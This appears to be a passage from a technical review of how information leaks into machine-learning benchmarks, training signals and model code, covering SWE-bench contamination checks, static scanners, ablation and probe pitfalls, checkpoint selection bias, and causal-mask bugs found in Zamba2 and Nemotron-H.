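These rates probably underestimate how many reports identify the right file, because the search recognises only exact matches. If the fix changed `forms/widgets.py`, a report that named "the widgets module in forms" would not count, even though it would show a programmer where to look. A match on the file name alone could occasionally be a coincidence, since large projects often have several files with the same name, but such false matches are probably rarer than missed ones.

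Leaked file names appeared in 63 SWE-bench Verified reports and in a similar number of reports in a control group of ordinary reports from the same projects. The difference was only six reports, which could easily be chance, so the 63 reports are not evidence that the benchmark is contaminated. People who report bugs often paste in error messages, which contain file names.

Similar rates do not show that the benchmark is free of leakage. The control fixes were also public, so a model could have trained on both groups, and a file name in a bug report does not show whether a model has memorised the repair. The file name was a problem only because the researchers wanted to measure memory; in the normal test, the agent is supposed to read the report and may use the name.

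Discarding every pair in which either report contained a match eliminated 98 of the 199 pairs. The remaining benchmark reports averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for the discarded ones. An auditor who filters out every match can therefore measure a noticeably different set of tasks.

Yang, Qin and colleagues also tried exact matching on models' answers. They gave two models a bug report and the name of the file and asked them to reconstruct the repair. A scorer counted an answer as a reproduction if it contained a distinctive line from the actual repair. It flagged 3 of 168 answers, and human reviewers rejected two of them. The reviewers found five real reproductions in the sample they checked, and the scorer had flagged one of these. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they were enough for the researchers to stop relying on the scorer.

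They applied the same caution in a broader audit of nine benchmark set-ups. They treated every text match as a lead that a person had to confirm, and did not record a channel as closed when evidence was missing. But human reviewers also make errors. Before discussing their answers, the two reviewers agreed on only four of nine judgements about whether a leak had occurred.

### Python code that passed its static checks

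The clearest recent measurement of what static checks miss comes from computer security. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) collected 1,355 Python samples from the datasets SecurityEval (hand-made security problems), RedCode (risky code for testing coding agents) and CyberNative (vulnerable code written by language models). They scanned every sample with Bandit and Semgrep, the two general-purpose scanners from the Agent Audit comparison, and removed any that either tool flagged. That left 654 apparently clean files.

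A language model then examined each clean file five times for vulnerabilities. The researchers kept the suspected flaws that came up in at least three of the five examinations, leaving 394 in 235 files. For each one, a second agent looked up the type of flaw, wrote an attack and ran it against the code in an isolated container without network access. To confirm that a program would run an attacker's commands, for example, the agent had to make it run one; an error message or a crash was not enough by itself. The researchers counted a flaw as confirmed only if at least three of five attempts succeeded.

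The 120 confirmed flaws were in 83 files, or 12.69 per cent of the files that had passed the static checks. Including flaws with partial evidence raises the total to 95 files, or 14.53 per cent. The results varied widely between datasets.

| Dataset | Samples at the start | Suspected flaws after static checks | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecurityEval | 121 | 37 | 2 (5.4%) |
| RedCode | 810 | 315 | 106 (33.7%) |
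| CyberNative | 424 | 42 | 12 (28.6%) |

Pourleyli and colleagues describe the overall rate as a lower bound for their collection, because the agent attacked only the files that the first model had flagged. The other 419 clean files could contain untested flaws. But the true rate could also be lower than reported, because the same model, GPT-5.4 nano, both proposed and confirmed the flaws, and no human expert checked its results. It confirmed all 15 suspected cases in which code used a predictable random-number generator where security matters. The researchers point out that demonstrating this weakness often requires little more than recognising the generator, so the confirmation step was hardly an independent test.

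The rate would probably be much lower in ordinary software, since two of the three datasets consist largely of code selected or written to be dangerous. It also covers security flaws, and an exploitable program is a different failure from an agent that receives its opponent's cards, so the rate doesn't show that one static leakage audit in eight misses something. The study does support the more general point that code can pass a static scan and still have a fault that appears as soon as someone runs it. The scanners never reported some categories of flaw, including the predictable random numbers, which suggests that they had no suitable rules for those categories. A leakage audit likewise reports nothing about a channel that isn't on its list.

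### Why accuracy figures do not carry over

An auditor might hope to allow for these errors by looking up a tool's published precision and recall. Those figures describe the test set as much as the tool, and precision in particular depends on how common leaks are. If *p* is the share of cases that really are leaks, *r* is the recall, and *f* is the share of clean cases that the tool wrongly flags, then

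precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In the notebook analyser's labelled sample, about 21 per cent of cases were leaks. The analyser caught 67.8 per cent of the leaks and wrongly flagged one in 223 of the clean cases, which gives the published precision of 97.6 per cent. In a carefully written codebase where only one case in a hundred is a leak, precision would fall to about 60 per cent even if those two rates stayed the same. At one leak in a thousand, it would fall to about 13 per cent, and most of the warnings would be false.

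These estimates are also fragile, because *f* is based on a single false alarm. With three false alarms, the precision on the labelled notebooks would still have been 93 per cent, but at one leak in a hundred it would have been about 34 per cent.

Recall depends on which kinds of leak are present and how the code is written. The notebook analyser missed several leaks because they involved libraries that its developers had not covered. An agent's training code may rely mostly on such libraries and on a private simulator. *PyCG* (2021) shows how far results can drop between small examples and real software. The tool found every call in 103 of 112 tiny programs, each written to test one feature of Python, but only 61.9 per cent of the calls in fabric, a real project.

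The labels in a test set may also be wrong. *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?* (2018) criticises DroidBench, a popular set of 190 small phone apps, because it often gives the number of leaks in an app without identifying their sources and sinks. A tool could therefore match that number while reporting the wrong leaks. *BenchPress* (2019), which examines how well such collections represent real apps, notes that an earlier check of DroidBench and two similar collections found some false labels.

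Labels made carefully by hand can also be wrong. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski used hand-drawn call graphs for comparison, which took an average of ten hours per project to make. In asciinema, the hand-drawn graph and Joern's both showed the same 66 functions as unreachable, but 57 of them ran. The makers may not have counted property reads and `with` statements as calls, which could explain part of the discrepancy. Even so, an evaluation against the hand-drawn graph would have scored Joern as correct on all 66.

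In a new codebase, an auditor can estimate precision by checking each warning. Recall is harder to estimate because it requires the total number of real leaks, including those the tool missed, and a complete list rarely exists for real software.

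## When a trained network uses leaked information

An auditor can sometimes tell from a manifest that a delivered value would add information, since that is a property of the environment. The manifest doesn't show whether a trained network depends on the value, because that varies with the network's weights.

### Added information in bits

Write H for the protected information, O for everything the agent may know at that moment, and M for the delivered value. All three vary from game to game. The added information is the conditional mutual information

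I(H; M | O) = Σ P(h, m, o) log₂ [ P(h | m, o) / P(h | o) ]

where the sum covers every combination of values that can occur. In words, it is the average amount by which M reduces the uncertainty about H for an ideal observer who already knows O. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. The sum is zero exactly when M never changes the ideal observer's beliefs about H.

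In a noisier version of the hidden-bit game, H is still a fair bit, but the agent now receives a permitted hint, O, that matches H in 60 per cent of games. The faulty mask entry, M, matches H in 80 per cent. Given H, the errors in O and M are independent. A correct guess earns one point, so the agent has no reason to pass.

The uncertainty about a bit that equals 1 with probability *p* is U(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). With the hint alone, the ideal observer's uncertainty is U(0.6), or 0.971 bits. The effect of the mask depends on whether it agrees with the hint:

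- They agree in 56 per cent of games (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). Both are then right with probability 0.48/0.56, or 0.857, which leaves 0.592 bits of uncertainty.
- They disagree in the other 44 per cent. The mask is then right with probability 0.32/0.44, or 0.727, which leaves 0.845 bits.

The average is 0.56 × 0.592 + 0.44 × 0.845 = 0.703 bits, so the mask adds 0.971 − 0.703, or about 0.27 bits.

An auditor who tests M without taking O into account can report a leak that isn't there or miss one that is. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) calls information redundant if another input also supplies it, and synergistic if only a combination of inputs supplies it. A mask that copied the hint exactly would be redundant. It would match H in 60 per cent of games and look like a leak, but would add zero bits.

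For an example of a synergistic leak, suppose the game shuffles its two guess buttons with a coin flip and openly shows the agent the result. A faulty field then reports whether the winning button is on the left or the right. Whatever the value of H, the field is equally likely to report either side, so on its own it gives no information about H. Combined with the shuffle result, it reveals H completely, so it adds a full bit. A search for fields that individually correlate with H would miss this leak.

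For an agent with memory, O includes everything the agent was allowed to see earlier. If a card lay face up two rounds ago, a mask that reveals the card now adds nothing to what the agent was permitted to know. A network whose memory no longer holds the card may still act on the mask.

### Dependence in a trained network

Let π(a | o, m) be the probability that the network takes action *a* when it receives *o* and *m*. The network depends on M through its inputs if

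π(a | o, do(M = m)) ≠ π(a | o, do(M = m′))

for some action, some permitted input that can occur, and some pair of values *m* and *m′*. The "do" means that someone sets M by hand and leaves the other inputs alone. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use nearly the same definition. An agent's policy "responds" to a variable if setting that variable changes the decision in at least one situation, with all random factors held fixed.

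An auditor who watches the network without setting M can be misled. A network that follows the hint and ignores the mask still picks the action that matches the mask in 56 per cent of games, because the hint and the mask both tend to match H. The auditor would see a correlation between mask and action even though the mask doesn't influence the action.

The auditor sets M rather than H because changing H also changes the hint, and a well-trained network should respond to the hint. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case in which a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school. In this example, race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects grades. An optimal predictor therefore responds to race through the school, even though it isn't given the applicant's race.

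Now compare two networks trained in the noisy game. One follows the hint and the other follows the mask.

| | Follows the hint | Follows the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest entry for the mask | Path to the network's input | Path to the network's input |
| Score with the leak | 60% | 80% |
| Score after replacing the mask entry with a fair coin | 60% | 50% |
| Score of a new network trained without the mask | 60% | 60% |

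The manifest entry and the added information, 0.27 bits, are the same for both.

Replacing an input to a trained network with noise is a kind of ablation, a test that disables one part of a system and measures the change. Here it lowers the mask-following network's score by 30 points. But the leak added only 20 points, since a new network trained without the mask would learn to follow the hint and score 60 per cent. The ablation overstates the leak's benefit because the mask-following network didn't need the hint during training and can't switch to using it when the mask is replaced. A developer who subtracted 30 points from the published score would estimate the agent's score without the leak at 50 per cent, the same as random guessing.

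Everitt and colleagues define an input as material if the best attainable score is lower without it. The mask is material by this definition because the best attainable score is 80 with it and 60 without it. This 20-point difference does not depend on which network the developer trained.

A gentler ablation shuffles the mask only among games with the same hint. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) uses this kind of shuffle to remove the information unique to one input while keeping its usual relationship to the others. The mask-following network would score 51.2 per cent, slightly better than chance, because the shuffled mask still agrees with the hint in 56 per cent of games. The drop would be 28.8 points, which still overestimates the benefit.

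### Why a network may ignore an informative input

Leaked information is sometimes useless in the task. For a network that already follows the mask, the hint still adds about 0.02 bits of information about H. But the mask is the better guess whether or not the hint agrees with it, so the hint cannot raise the score. The hint would help if the agent had to state its confidence or choose the size of a bet.

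For the same reason, we can't conclude that an input is uninformative just because a network doesn't use it. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) states that if the restricted shuffle changes a model's performance, the input carries information about the target beyond what the other inputs provide. The converse does not hold in general, but it does for models that are optimal under cross-entropy, a training loss that scores the probabilities a model assigns. Such a model would use even the 0.02 bits, whereas an agent that earns points only for correct guesses has no reason to.

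A useful signal can also be too weak to learn. Suppose the mask matched H in 61 per cent of games instead of 80. Following it would beat the hint by one percentage point, but that advantage would reach twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an average) only after about 19,000 games. Training updates are subject to the same noise, even though training algorithms do not run this test, and training may stop before the advantage has changed the weights.

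An agent may need more training, or different training, to remember even a strong signal. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to copy an expert on a test that shows one bit at the start, hides it, and asks for it at the end. Every network received the bit and needed it. With ordinary imitation training, seven of eight networks passed at a delay setting of 10, four passed at 30, and none passed at 100. When the networks were also trained to predict the expert's later actions, all eight passed at 30 and two passed at 100. The same kind of network could therefore hold the bit, so the failures at the shorter delays were due to training.

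In a robot version of the work, Li and colleagues found a policy that held its arm in different positions, 5.7 cm apart on average, depending on where it would later have to put an object. The arm's posture therefore contained the information the policy needed, yet the policy chose the place no better than chance. The researchers describe this as memory that is "written but not read".

Finally, a network may learn an easy cue instead of a more predictive one. On the artificial datasets in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks relied exclusively on the simplest feature even when all the complex features predicted the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how easily a network could extract each feature, for instance by making one object larger in the image, and found that networks could rely on a large object over a smaller one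 that predicted better. This probably happens because networks learn from their errors, and a network that already predicts most cases from one cue makes few. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses this idea to explain why networks that classify textures learned a few coarse cues and neglected finer, more predictive ones.

These experiments used classifiers rather than agents, but the same bias could make a leak to an agent either harmless or more damaging. The network may rely on a simple permitted cue instead of a leak spread across a long error message. However, a leak in a single number may be so easy to use that the network never learns a permitted strategy that would have scored higher.

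### Why a network may rely on a redundant input

Suppose the mask entry is an exact copy of the hint. The copy adds no information, and a network that follows either one scores 60 per cent. Nothing in the reward favours the original over the copy, so the choice may depend on the random initial weights. If the network follows the copy, replacing the copy with a coin flip lowers the score from 60 to 50 per cent. An auditor could easily report this as a 10-point leak, although a network trained without the copy would also score 60.

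The restricted shuffle avoids this mistake. An exact copy of the hint has the same value in every game with that hint, so shuffling the copy among those games changes nothing. But the test misses that the network relies on the copy. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) discusses the general trade-off between describing the model's mechanism, as unrestricted tests do, and describing relationships in the data, as restricted tests do.

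Replacing a redundant input also creates combinations that never appeared in training, such as a hint of 1 with a "copy" of 0. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that a flexible model's behaviour on such combinations can make an input look more important than it is. One of its alternatives is to scramble the input and train a new model on the scrambled data. Scrambling the input instead of deleting it keeps the number of inputs the same, so the comparison is fairer. The drawback is that the method requires another training run.

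Redundancy can also hide a real leak. If two faulty fields both carry the mask entry, each adds zero bits once the observer knows the other. *MCIR* (2026), a method for scoring inputs, is designed to give such an input zero importance. A developer who closes one field and retrains will still get 80 per cent and may conclude that the field was harmless. An auditor should therefore group the manifest entries that could carry the same protected value and measure what the group adds beyond the permitted inputs.

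### Critics that see the hidden state

Some leaks never pass through the agent's inputs, so changing those inputs will not reveal them. The standard example is a leak through the critic. Suppose in the noisy game, the critic sees H during training but the actor sees only the hint.

When the hint is 1, the critic assigns "guess 1" a value of 1 point if H is 1 and 0 points if H is 0. The first case occurs 60 per cent of the time, so the actor's updates have the same average effect as if the value were always 0.6, which is the value a critic given only the hint would assign. The actor therefore learns to follow the hint and scores 60 per cent.

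In longer games, the averaging can fail for a critic that sees only the state, which causes the bias that Louette and colleagues noted. Two histories can lead to the same state but leave the actor with different memories, and therefore different future actions. A single value for that state can then be wrong for both histories. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) confirms that the bias also occurs in games of fixed length, and *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that adding the history to the critic's input removes the bias for teams of agents too. This bias is a fault in the training signal and does not give the actor the hidden state.

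The critic can still affect the result. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero, 2021) found that a critic with both the history and the state led to better policies, faster learning, or both, compared with a critic that saw only the history. With the same amount of training, the agent's weights and score may therefore depend on protected information that the agent never learns. That undermines a claim that the agent learned from permitted information alone, but not a claim about how well it plays without seeing the state.

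### Teachers that see the answer

A teacher influences the weights more directly than a critic does. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which one language model is both student and teacher. The student receives a question, and the teacher also receives a reference solution. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's.

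They prove that the training loss has two parts:

loss = mismatch with the average teacher + I(Y; R | X)

Here Y is the next word, R is the reference solution, and X is the question and the text so far. The "average teacher" averages the teacher's probabilities over all the solutions the question leaves possible. The second term has the same form as added information, and measures how much the teacher's next word depends on the solution beyond what the question determines. A student that cannot see R can remove the mismatch but not this second term.

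Over 100 training steps in these experiments, the student increasingly mentioned information it did not have. Its accuracy on validation questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. In one answer, the student wrote that "the reference solution" used nine values, though nobody had given it a solution. This remark clearly shows that the teacher's extra input changed the student's weights, but it is weaker evidence that the student had learned the solution, because it could have learned the phrase and made up the rest.

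The researchers argue that each training example pulls the weights towards its own reference solution, and that these pulls need not cancel out even though they average zero. Over time, the weights can come to link questions with solutions when each question keeps the same solution throughout training.

The outcome is different if the protected information is new every time. *PAST* (2026) gives a proof for a task that closely resembles the hidden-bit game. A student must write a string of bits, and a checker accepts the string only if all the bits are the same. The student starts by writing random bits, so a ten-bit string is accepted once in 512 attempts. The teacher knows in advance the last bit of the student's attempt and recommends it at every position, so the teacher would always succeed by following its own advice. But the student cannot predict that bit. Averaged over many attempts,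 the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often, which matches how often the student already writes them, so exact training on that average changes nothing.

An extra input can make a teacher much better without helping the student. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small model continuing from its own failed attempts reached the right answer in 37 per cent of cases. When the same model acted as the teacher, it did so in 77 per cent of cases if given the reference solution and 32 per cent if given an unrelated one. The paper's analysis predicts that copying such a teacher can leave the student less certain, because the student has to match an average over solutions it is not given.

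A student may also copy the teacher's manner without learning what the teacher knows. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this training method, notes that a teacher that already knows the answer stops hesitating. If a student copies this confidence, the leak has affected its weights, but the student has no protected information and may well perform worse.

### The best of twenty checkpoints

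A calculation shows how much luck can add to the score of a checkpoint chosen by its test score. Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good checkpoints, each with a 60 per cent chance of answering any given question correctly. The developer scores them on the same hidden test of 100 questions and reports the best result.

One checkpoint's score typically varies by about 4.9 points around 60 per cent. If F(*k*) is the probability that one checkpoint gets at most *k* questions right, and the checkpoints make independent errors, the probability that the best of the 20 gets at most *k* is F(*k*)²⁰. The best score therefore averages about 69 per cent. The chosen checkpoint would still average 60 per cent on new questions, so the nine-point gain is due to luck.

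Choosing one of 20 checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the test. This is far too little to store 100 answers but enough to cause a nine-point error. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) develops the general theory, in which limiting the information a choice uses about the data also limits the bias in the reported result.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Checkpoints from one training run usually fail on many of the same questions. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.75, the gain falls by half, to about 4.6 points, under a standard approximation. If all 20 checkpoints give identical answers, there is no gain. A longer test also reduces the gain, to about three points with 1,000 questions and independent errors.

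Published examples vary in the same way. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compared ways of reporting results from 24 training set-ups for language models. Reporting the best checkpoint, instead of the one at a fixed amount of training, raised scores by an average of 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the paper's own methods. Some of this gain may be real, since a network can get worse late in training. The main rankings stayed the same, but several set-ups less than a point apart changed order.

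*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) chose a checkpoint using its evaluation questions and found that this made no visible difference to its scores. To check, the researchers repeatedly split the 100 prompts in two, chose a checkpoint on one part and scored it on the other. Across 200 splits, scores on the held-out prompts matched the reported scores.

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a similar split to measure the bias directly. The researchers choose a checkpoint on half the questions and score it on both halves. If it consistently scores higher on the half used to choose it, the difference is the bias. They also consider choosing the checkpoint that agrees most with the others, which doesn't require the correct answers but still uses the test questions. If those questions are protected, a manifest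 should list this method as a channel too.

Reporting the final checkpoint avoids this leak, and *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a common default. But the final checkpoint may not be the best one, and the paper notes that researchers have rarely studied how reliable different selection rules are.

### A leak planted in a robot's observations

The amount of information a leak adds may not show whether a network depends on it, so an auditor might look for signs of dependence in the network's behaviour or memory. Li and colleagues tested this idea on simulated robot arms after finding several accidental leaks in their own tasks.

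In one accidental leak, the camera took each picture a step too late, so the picture for placing an object already showed where the arm was putting it. In another, heavier objects came to rest slightly further forward when the arm set them down. A separate classifier could identify an object's weight class from the later observations with 88.5 per cent accuracy, against 25 per cent by chance. After the researchers returned each object to a fixed position, the classifier did no better than chance. Someone reading the code could easily miss this leak, because the weight affected the observation only through the simulated physics.

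In the controlled test, the arm received an early cue that determined how to grasp an object and which of two slots to place it in. The arm then waited, grasped the object, waited again and placed it. During the second wait, it needed to retain one bit, the choice of slot. The network's only built-in memory was a code with 16 possible values, so the researchers could measure how much the network was storing.

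They then planted a leak by shifting the object's observed height up or down during the second wait, depending on the correct slot, on top of 2 mm of sensor noise. They tried shifts of 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 mm and trained 16 policies from different random seeds at each setting. They tested each policy with the same leak it was trained with.

They expected that a policy using the leak would need less memory. Before the runs, they decided to flag any policy that chose the slot correctly while storing less than 0.9 bits during the second wait. After seeing the results, they also tried flagging policies that chose correctly but whose memory did not reliably identify the slot during that wait.

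| Height shift | Task success | Correct policies, of 16 | Flagged for low memory | Flagged for unreliable slot memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 mm | 52% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 mm | 61% | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 mm | 83% | 15 | 0 | 11 |
| 4 mm | 84% | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 mm | 96% | 16 | 0 | 4 |

Judged only by success, the agents trained in the most contaminated setting were the best. The smallest leak carried information but had no clear benefit. If the sensor noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 mm, one reading with a 0.5 mm shift identifies the slot about 60 per cent of the time, about as often as the hint in the noisy game.

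A leak can make memory unnecessary without reducing how much of it the network uses. Policies that no longer needed to remember the slot often stored something else, and at 2 mm the correct ones stored between 1.0 and 2.7 bits. The rule chosen in advance flagged only one of the 96 policies.

The later rule worked better, but the number of policies it flagged fell from 11 to 8 to 4 as the leak grew from 2 to 8 mm. At 8 mm, a network could copy the slot from the leaked height into its memory during the wait, so its memory looked normal. A broader version of the rule, which also checked memory during the first wait and the grasp, flagged 11, 8 and 13 policies at the same leak sizes. Neither count rose steadily with the size of the leak, so an auditor could not use either to estimate it.

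On separate recordings without the planted leak, the narrower rule flagged none of the 166 correct policies trained in the ordinary way, but 18 of the 627 correct policies across all training methods. The broader rule flagged 9 and 51, respectively. Li and colleagues call these figures "empirical alarm rates, not a leakage certificate". Their theory applies to policies that copy the expert perfectly, but the test counted a policy as correct if it chose the wrong slot less than 5 per cent of the time. They calculate that a policy with a 4 per cent error rate could fail the memory check without any leak.

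They recommend testing the observations directly, as they did with the weight classifier. That test measures the information a leak adds, not whether the network depends on it. The flags also don't show how any one policy would behave without the leak, because the height shift stayed in place throughout testing. Finding that out requires changing the leaked value and running the same network again.

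## Tests that change the hidden information and watch the network

The most direct way to test whether a trained network depends on protected information is to change that information, keep everything the agent is allowed to know the same, and run the network again. If the probabilities of its actions change, the network depends on the protected information in that situation. Nothing else differed between the two runs, so the change can't be due to something merely correlated with the protected information.

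### Two runs of one game

Suppose an auditor of the noisy hidden-bit game has a recorded game in which the hidden bit is 0, the permitted hint is 1 and the faulty mask entry is 0. They set the bit to 1 in the environment, hold the hint at 1, and reuse the same random draws. The environment's code then recomputes the mask entry, which becomes 1. The auditor gives both observations to the network and compares the action probabilities and the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

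A changed activation is weaker evidence than a changed action, as a very small network can show. Let its only layer store the hint as *u* and the mask entry as *v*, and let it guess 1 with probability

σ(*a*(2*u* − 1) + *b*(2*v* − 1))

where *a* and *b* are weights and the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 0, the network follows the hint. The activation *v* changes from 0 to 1 between the two runs, but the probability of guessing 1 is 98.2 per cent both times. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 4, *v* changes in exactly the same way, and the probability rises from 1.8 to 98.2 per cent. The leaked value reaches the same layer of both networks, and only the second one acts on it.

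The auditor could also leave the bit alone and set the mask entry by hand. Changing the bit at its source also covers channels that the auditor forgot to list, since any observation field that carries the bit will carry the new value. Setting one delivered value at a time is still useful afterwards for finding which channel the network relies on.

In longer games, the new hidden value must be possible given what the player has seen. Leduc poker has six cards, two of each rank, so if a player holds one king and the other is face up, the opponent cannot have a king. If the network has a memory, the auditor must replay the game from the start, because the memory may otherwise keep traces of the old value. The opponent might also play differently with a different card, which would change what the player is permitted to see, so the auditor forces both players to repeat their recorded moves and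 compares the probabilities at each step.

The test uses the same weights in both runs, so it can't detect a leak that already changed those weights during training, such as a test answer that a coding agent memorised.

### Ablations, gradients and probes

Ablation also changes an input, but it usually measures an average score over many games, and it can overstate how much a leak helps, as it did for the mask-following network. Comparing two runs avoids that error because it doesn't measure benefit. It will flag a network whose probabilities shift by a tenth of a per cent, even if the shift never changes a result.

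A gradient test computes the slope of the network's output with respect to each input, which is how fast the output changes as that input moves slightly. One forward pass and one backward pass give the slope for every input. But the slope at one point can be a poor guide to the effect of a full change. In the small network with *a* = 0 and *b* = 10, switching the mask entry *v* from 0 to 1 raises the probability of guessing 1 from almost 0 to almost 1, even though the slope at *v* = 0 is only about 0.0009.

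A probe is a small model trained to read a variable from a network's activations. For a leakage audit, the variable would be the protected information. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) cites work by Immertreu and colleagues, who used probes and found rudimentary models of the world and of the self in trained agents.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In the hint-following network above, *v* still holds the mask entry, so a probe could read the hidden bit correctly in 80 per cent of games, even though *v* has no effect on the guess because *b* = 0. A real example is Li and colleagues' robot arm, whose policy did not use the information in its posture.

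Probes need a baseline too. If a probe reads the bit correctly in 60 per cent of games, that isn't evidence of a leak, because the permitted hint alone allows that accuracy. The auditor should train a second probe on the permitted inputs and look at the difference. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, since the network may store it in a form that the probe can't decode. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, the auditor has to overwrite the activation and see whether the action changes, which again means comparing two runs.

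### Changing the last token

*The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-run comparison to language models, which predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The protected information is the later tokens. During training, and in many evaluations, the program feeds in the whole text at once and scores the predictions at every position, so only the network's code keeps later tokens from affecting earlier predictions. If that code fails, the model can use later tokens to make its predictions, and its training and test results improve.

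Kim and colleagues wrote their test after finding three such bugs in their own models, none of which had caused anything odd in the usual training records. They call the property that a correct model must have prefix invariance. If two texts *x* and *x′* agree at every position up to and including *t*, then

*h*_ℓ(*x*)[*t*] = *h*_ℓ(*x′*)[*t*]

for every layer ℓ, where *h*_ℓ(*x*)[*t*] stands for that layer's activations at position *t*.

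To test it, they generate a text of random tokens, copy it, and replace the last token of the copy with a different one. They run the model once on each text and record what every layer produces. For each layer, they then find the largest difference between the two runs, leaving out the last position, which is supposed to differ:

Δ_ℓ = max |*h*_ℓ(*x*)[*t*] − *h*_ℓ(*x′*)[*t*]|, over all positions *t* before the last

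The leak begins at the first layer where Δ exceeds a small threshold, normally one millionth. The whole scan took at most half a second on an ordinary processor for a model with 135 million weights.

The threshold hardly matters, because in a correct model the difference should be exactly zero. At every earlier position, the computer does the same arithmetic on the same numbers in both runs. Kim and colleagues checked this bit by bit in four public models and found no difference in any layer.

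They then planted faults in eight public models. They used eight kinds of fault, such as adding the next position's output to the current one or adding an average over the whole text, and put each in an early, a middle and a late layer. The test identified the right layer in all 192 trials. These faults generally added the leaked material at full strength. With weaker faults, the test could still detect a leak but identify a later layer as the source. In one model, LFM2-1.2B, it attributed faults in layer 8 to layer 11 whenever their strength was a tenth or less.

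On 96 of the trials, spread over four models, they compared their test with other methods.

| Method | Faults found, of 96 | Right layer named |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs, compared at every layer | 96 | 96 |
| Two runs, compared only at the final output | 96 | 0 |
| Gradient test | 96 | 96 |
| Shuffling the second half of the text and checking predictions in the first half | 71 | 0 |
| Inspecting attention-mask settings | 0 | 0 |

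An auditor who only needs to know whether a model leaks can therefore compare the final outputs. The layer matters to whoever has to fix the code. The gradient test did equally well, but it needs more memory and doesn't work where part of the network has no usable gradient, as with some compressed weights.

The shuffling method missed 25 faults, and the published counts imply that 24 of these reach only one position ahead. At the last position the method scores, the next token lies just before the shuffled half, so a fault that reaches one token ahead never reads anything the auditor changed. An intervention test on an agent can likewise miss a leak if the auditor changes the wrong part of the hidden information.

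Mask inspection, a static check of the settings meant to stop each position from drawing on later ones, found none of the 192 planted faults. But Kim and colleagues planted every fault in a layer's output, after the attention step, so the mask settings were still correct. The zero result follows from this setup and doesn't estimate how many real bugs a mask review would miss. One of the three bugs in their own models was a wrong condition inside an attention function, which someone reading the function might have caught. Their broader point still holds, since two of the eight models have no attention mask to inspect.

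### Leaks in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H

A different static check, in the same study, did find a real leak. Many recent language models replace some of their attention layers with a scan, which passes a running summary of the text from left to right. For speed, the code cuts the text into chunks, summarises each chunk, and then combines the summaries. The summary that enters chunk *i* should be

*C*ᵢ = Σⱼ *D*ᵢⱼ *S*ⱼ

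where *S*ⱼ is the summary of an earlier stretch of text and *D*ᵢⱼ is a factor that makes older text count for less. The code sets *D*ᵢⱼ to zero whenever *j* is greater than *i*, so that nothing from later text can enter.

Kim and colleagues compared the six versions of this calculation in Transformers, a widely used library of model code, using the Mamba-2 version as the reference. Three others matched it, but the versions for Zamba2 and Nemotron-H summed over *i* instead of *j*. Because the factors *D*ᵢⱼ are computed from the text, summing over *i* brings in numbers that depend on later tokens, even though the table still contains the zeros meant to block them.

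The comparison needed no trained weights and predicted leaks in two of the six versions. Runtime tests confirmed both leaks. In Zamba2, changing the token at position 400 of a 512-token text altered the model's outputs from position 256 onward. In Nemotron-H, the researchers changed the last token of texts of different lengths.

| Length of text, in tokens | Largest change at an earlier position |
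|---|---|
| 64, 127 and 128 | 0 |
| 192 | 0.74 |
| 256 | 0.31 |
| 384 | 0.32 |

Of the two correct predictions, only the one for Nemotron-H was blind, because Kim and colleagues had found the Zamba2 leak before they compared the code. The three faulty lines are also identical in the two files, down to the spacing, so the models share a single mistake, which doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

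The leak doesn't appear in the first chunk because nothing comes before it, so its incoming summary is always zero and the error has no effect there. A text that fits into one chunk is therefore unaffected. Chunks are 128 tokens long in Nemotron-H and 256 in Zamba2, which is also the default in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Even a 257-token text showed no leak in Zamba2, as expected, because its second chunk contains only the token that the auditor changed.

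The researchers used 48-token texts in their earlier trials, and they acknowledge that they would have passed Zamba2 as clean at that length. The planted faults would not have revealed the problem, because a fault in a layer's output shows up in a text of any length. They now require the test text to be longer than every chunk or window in the model. An auditor can find those lengths by reading the code and configuration, so a static audit can help testers choose which conditions to try. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent might be a hand long enough to reach the round in which a particular field first appears.

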